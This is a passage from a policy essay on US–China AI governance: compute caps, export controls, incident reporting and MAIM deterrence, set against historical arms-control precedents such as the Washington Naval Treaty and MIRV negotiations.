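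Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. LaRoche and Panda recommend the opposite order, which is probably right for limits on compute.

Singapore wants a UN framework convention, a kind of treaty in which governments first agree on general aims and institutions, then negotiate specific limits later. This method worked quickly for the ozone layer. Governments signed a framework convention in 1985 and agreed two years later to cut the chemicals depleting it. Progress on climate change has been much slower under the same method.

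Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, doesn't want those later limits to include a halt, because he thinks it is too late to ask for a safety pause (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). In IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026), he compares AI to a fast car that needs brakes, seat belts and rules of the road. He also says that even an AI's creator who claims "absolute control of the kill switch is fooling you".

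In October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) says he wanted countries and companies to learn from one another's failures. More governments have taken up incident reporting than any other idea, probably because it doesn't require anyone to give up chips.

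### Should Washington extend its lead first?

Mahmood says American "policy hawks", none of whom the article names, eventually want an AI agreement with China modelled on Cold War arms control. By their figures, China produces about 4% as much AI compute as the United States, and most of what it uses comes from smuggled American chips or chips it rents remotely. American laboratories are six to twelve months ahead. The hawks first want to close the loopholes in export controls and extend that lead to as much as two years. Beijing might then sign before the terms got worse.

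Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wanted the United States to offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win.

The historical argument is that two countries have reached strategic arms agreements only when they were roughly equal, as when START and New START set the same limits for both, or when one of them decided that it couldn't win and accepted a disadvantage. The first case is an argument for letting China catch up, but the hawks are relying on China to decide that it can't win.

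The best precedent for a compute treaty between the United States and China is probably the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, though it had five members. Japan wanted a battleship fleet 70% the size of America's, but American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew it would settle for less. It accepted 60% because it couldn't afford to outbuild the United States. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and Japan left the treaty at the end of 1936. China might also sign while it is weaker and leave once it is stronger.

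Smaller agreements don't seem to require the two sides to be equally strong. In 1963 the United States had six or seven times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, yet the two countries agreed to set up a hotline and ban above-ground tests. So even if the hawks are right about a compute cap, the United States doesn't need to wait to agree to declare large training runs.

The hawks' figures may also understate China's supply of chips. The estimates that Patel cited put Chinese production at about a tenth of America's, more than twice the hawks' 4%. Production figures also leave out the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have already delivered, which would keep working even if better enforcement stopped new ones from reaching China.

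It would also take a long time to build a two-year lead. If tighter controls cut China's speed in half, the American lead, measured in months of American progress, would grow by half a month every month. A 12-month lead would take two years to reach 24 months, and a six-month lead would take three. Even if Chinese progress stopped completely, the United States would need another 12 to 18 months. If the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, AI could replace the best human researchers before the United States reached its ideal bargaining position.

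### The case for talking early

By contrast, the Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (July 2026) describes a new initiative whose organisers want governments, AI companies and security experts to shape the technology together "before today's choices become tomorrow's constraints".

The history of missiles with several warheads supports them. In 1968, the United States began testing missiles that could aim each warhead at a different target, about five years before the Soviet Union did. American negotiators didn't try very hard to ban them, because the United States was ahead. The Soviets then put more warheads on their larger missiles, and American planners worried for years that these warheads could destroy American missiles in a first strike. Henry Kissinger, who had overseen the negotiations, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought the consequences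 through.

Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. An open campaign for a two-year lead might provoke China. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a large lead also made the trailing state less willing to join a pause.

Supporters of waiting can fairly point out that early talks have produced very little so far and that governments couldn't yet verify compliance with a detailed cap. But governments could use the time to build and test verification tools together, which would be useful whenever they were ready to sign.

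Export controls are useful for bargaining only if Washington is willing to loosen them in return for concessions. China wants looser controls, which were one of Xi's main requests in September. But American policy has been unclear. The Nvidia chips that Trump had allowed China to buy still weren't being shipped in September, and in November his government tightened the rules again. Beijing could reasonably doubt that any concession on AI safety would get it the chips.

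If Washington traded chips for a cap, China could later use them to break the cap. The United States could reduce that risk by releasing chips only to sites open to inspectors, much as the MIRI draft would let members buy chips under monitoring.

### What do the two governments want?

Neither government has endorsed a compute cap. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. Trump has since written, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The incident channel is the main sign that Trump's officials also see a danger they can't handle alone.

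China's official statements put more weight on human control and sharing technology. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". This was partly a criticism of American chip controls, but many developing countries would probably object to a compute cap for the same reason.

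Dodge and Hochberg think China wants arms control because it would cheat while American courts made American companies obey, and because it is behind in both models and hardware and would benefit from slowing everyone else down. They see WAICO as a way for China to write the rules and gain technology. They compare it to President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of 1953, which spread nuclear knowledge that sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. Unlike the hawks Mahmood describes, they want the United States to keep its lead and never use it to bargain.

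A country in second place does gain if the leader stops. But if Beijing wanted a treaty to slow America down, it should be asking for limits on training, and Xinhua's accounts of the two summits mention none. Xi asked for more chips, which looks more like an attempt to catch up. Beijing may also fear AI, since Mahmood reports that China's spy chief has called it a serious threat to the Communist Party's rule.

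### Have governments adopted deterrence by sabotage?

The published results of the September and November summits neither endorse nor reject MAIM. This is weak evidence about what officials think, because governments seldom announce that they are preparing to hack a rival. The 2026 attacks on data centres aren't evidence of a MAIM policy, because they all took place in existing wars.

Two of September's agreements could make a standoff over AI less dangerous. In one, the American and Chinese armed forces promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The other, the incident channel, could in principle carry the warnings that MAIM depends on, though neither government has said it would use the channel this way. If Chinese hackers ruined an American training run, the two sides would first have to decide whether sabotage counted as an incident.
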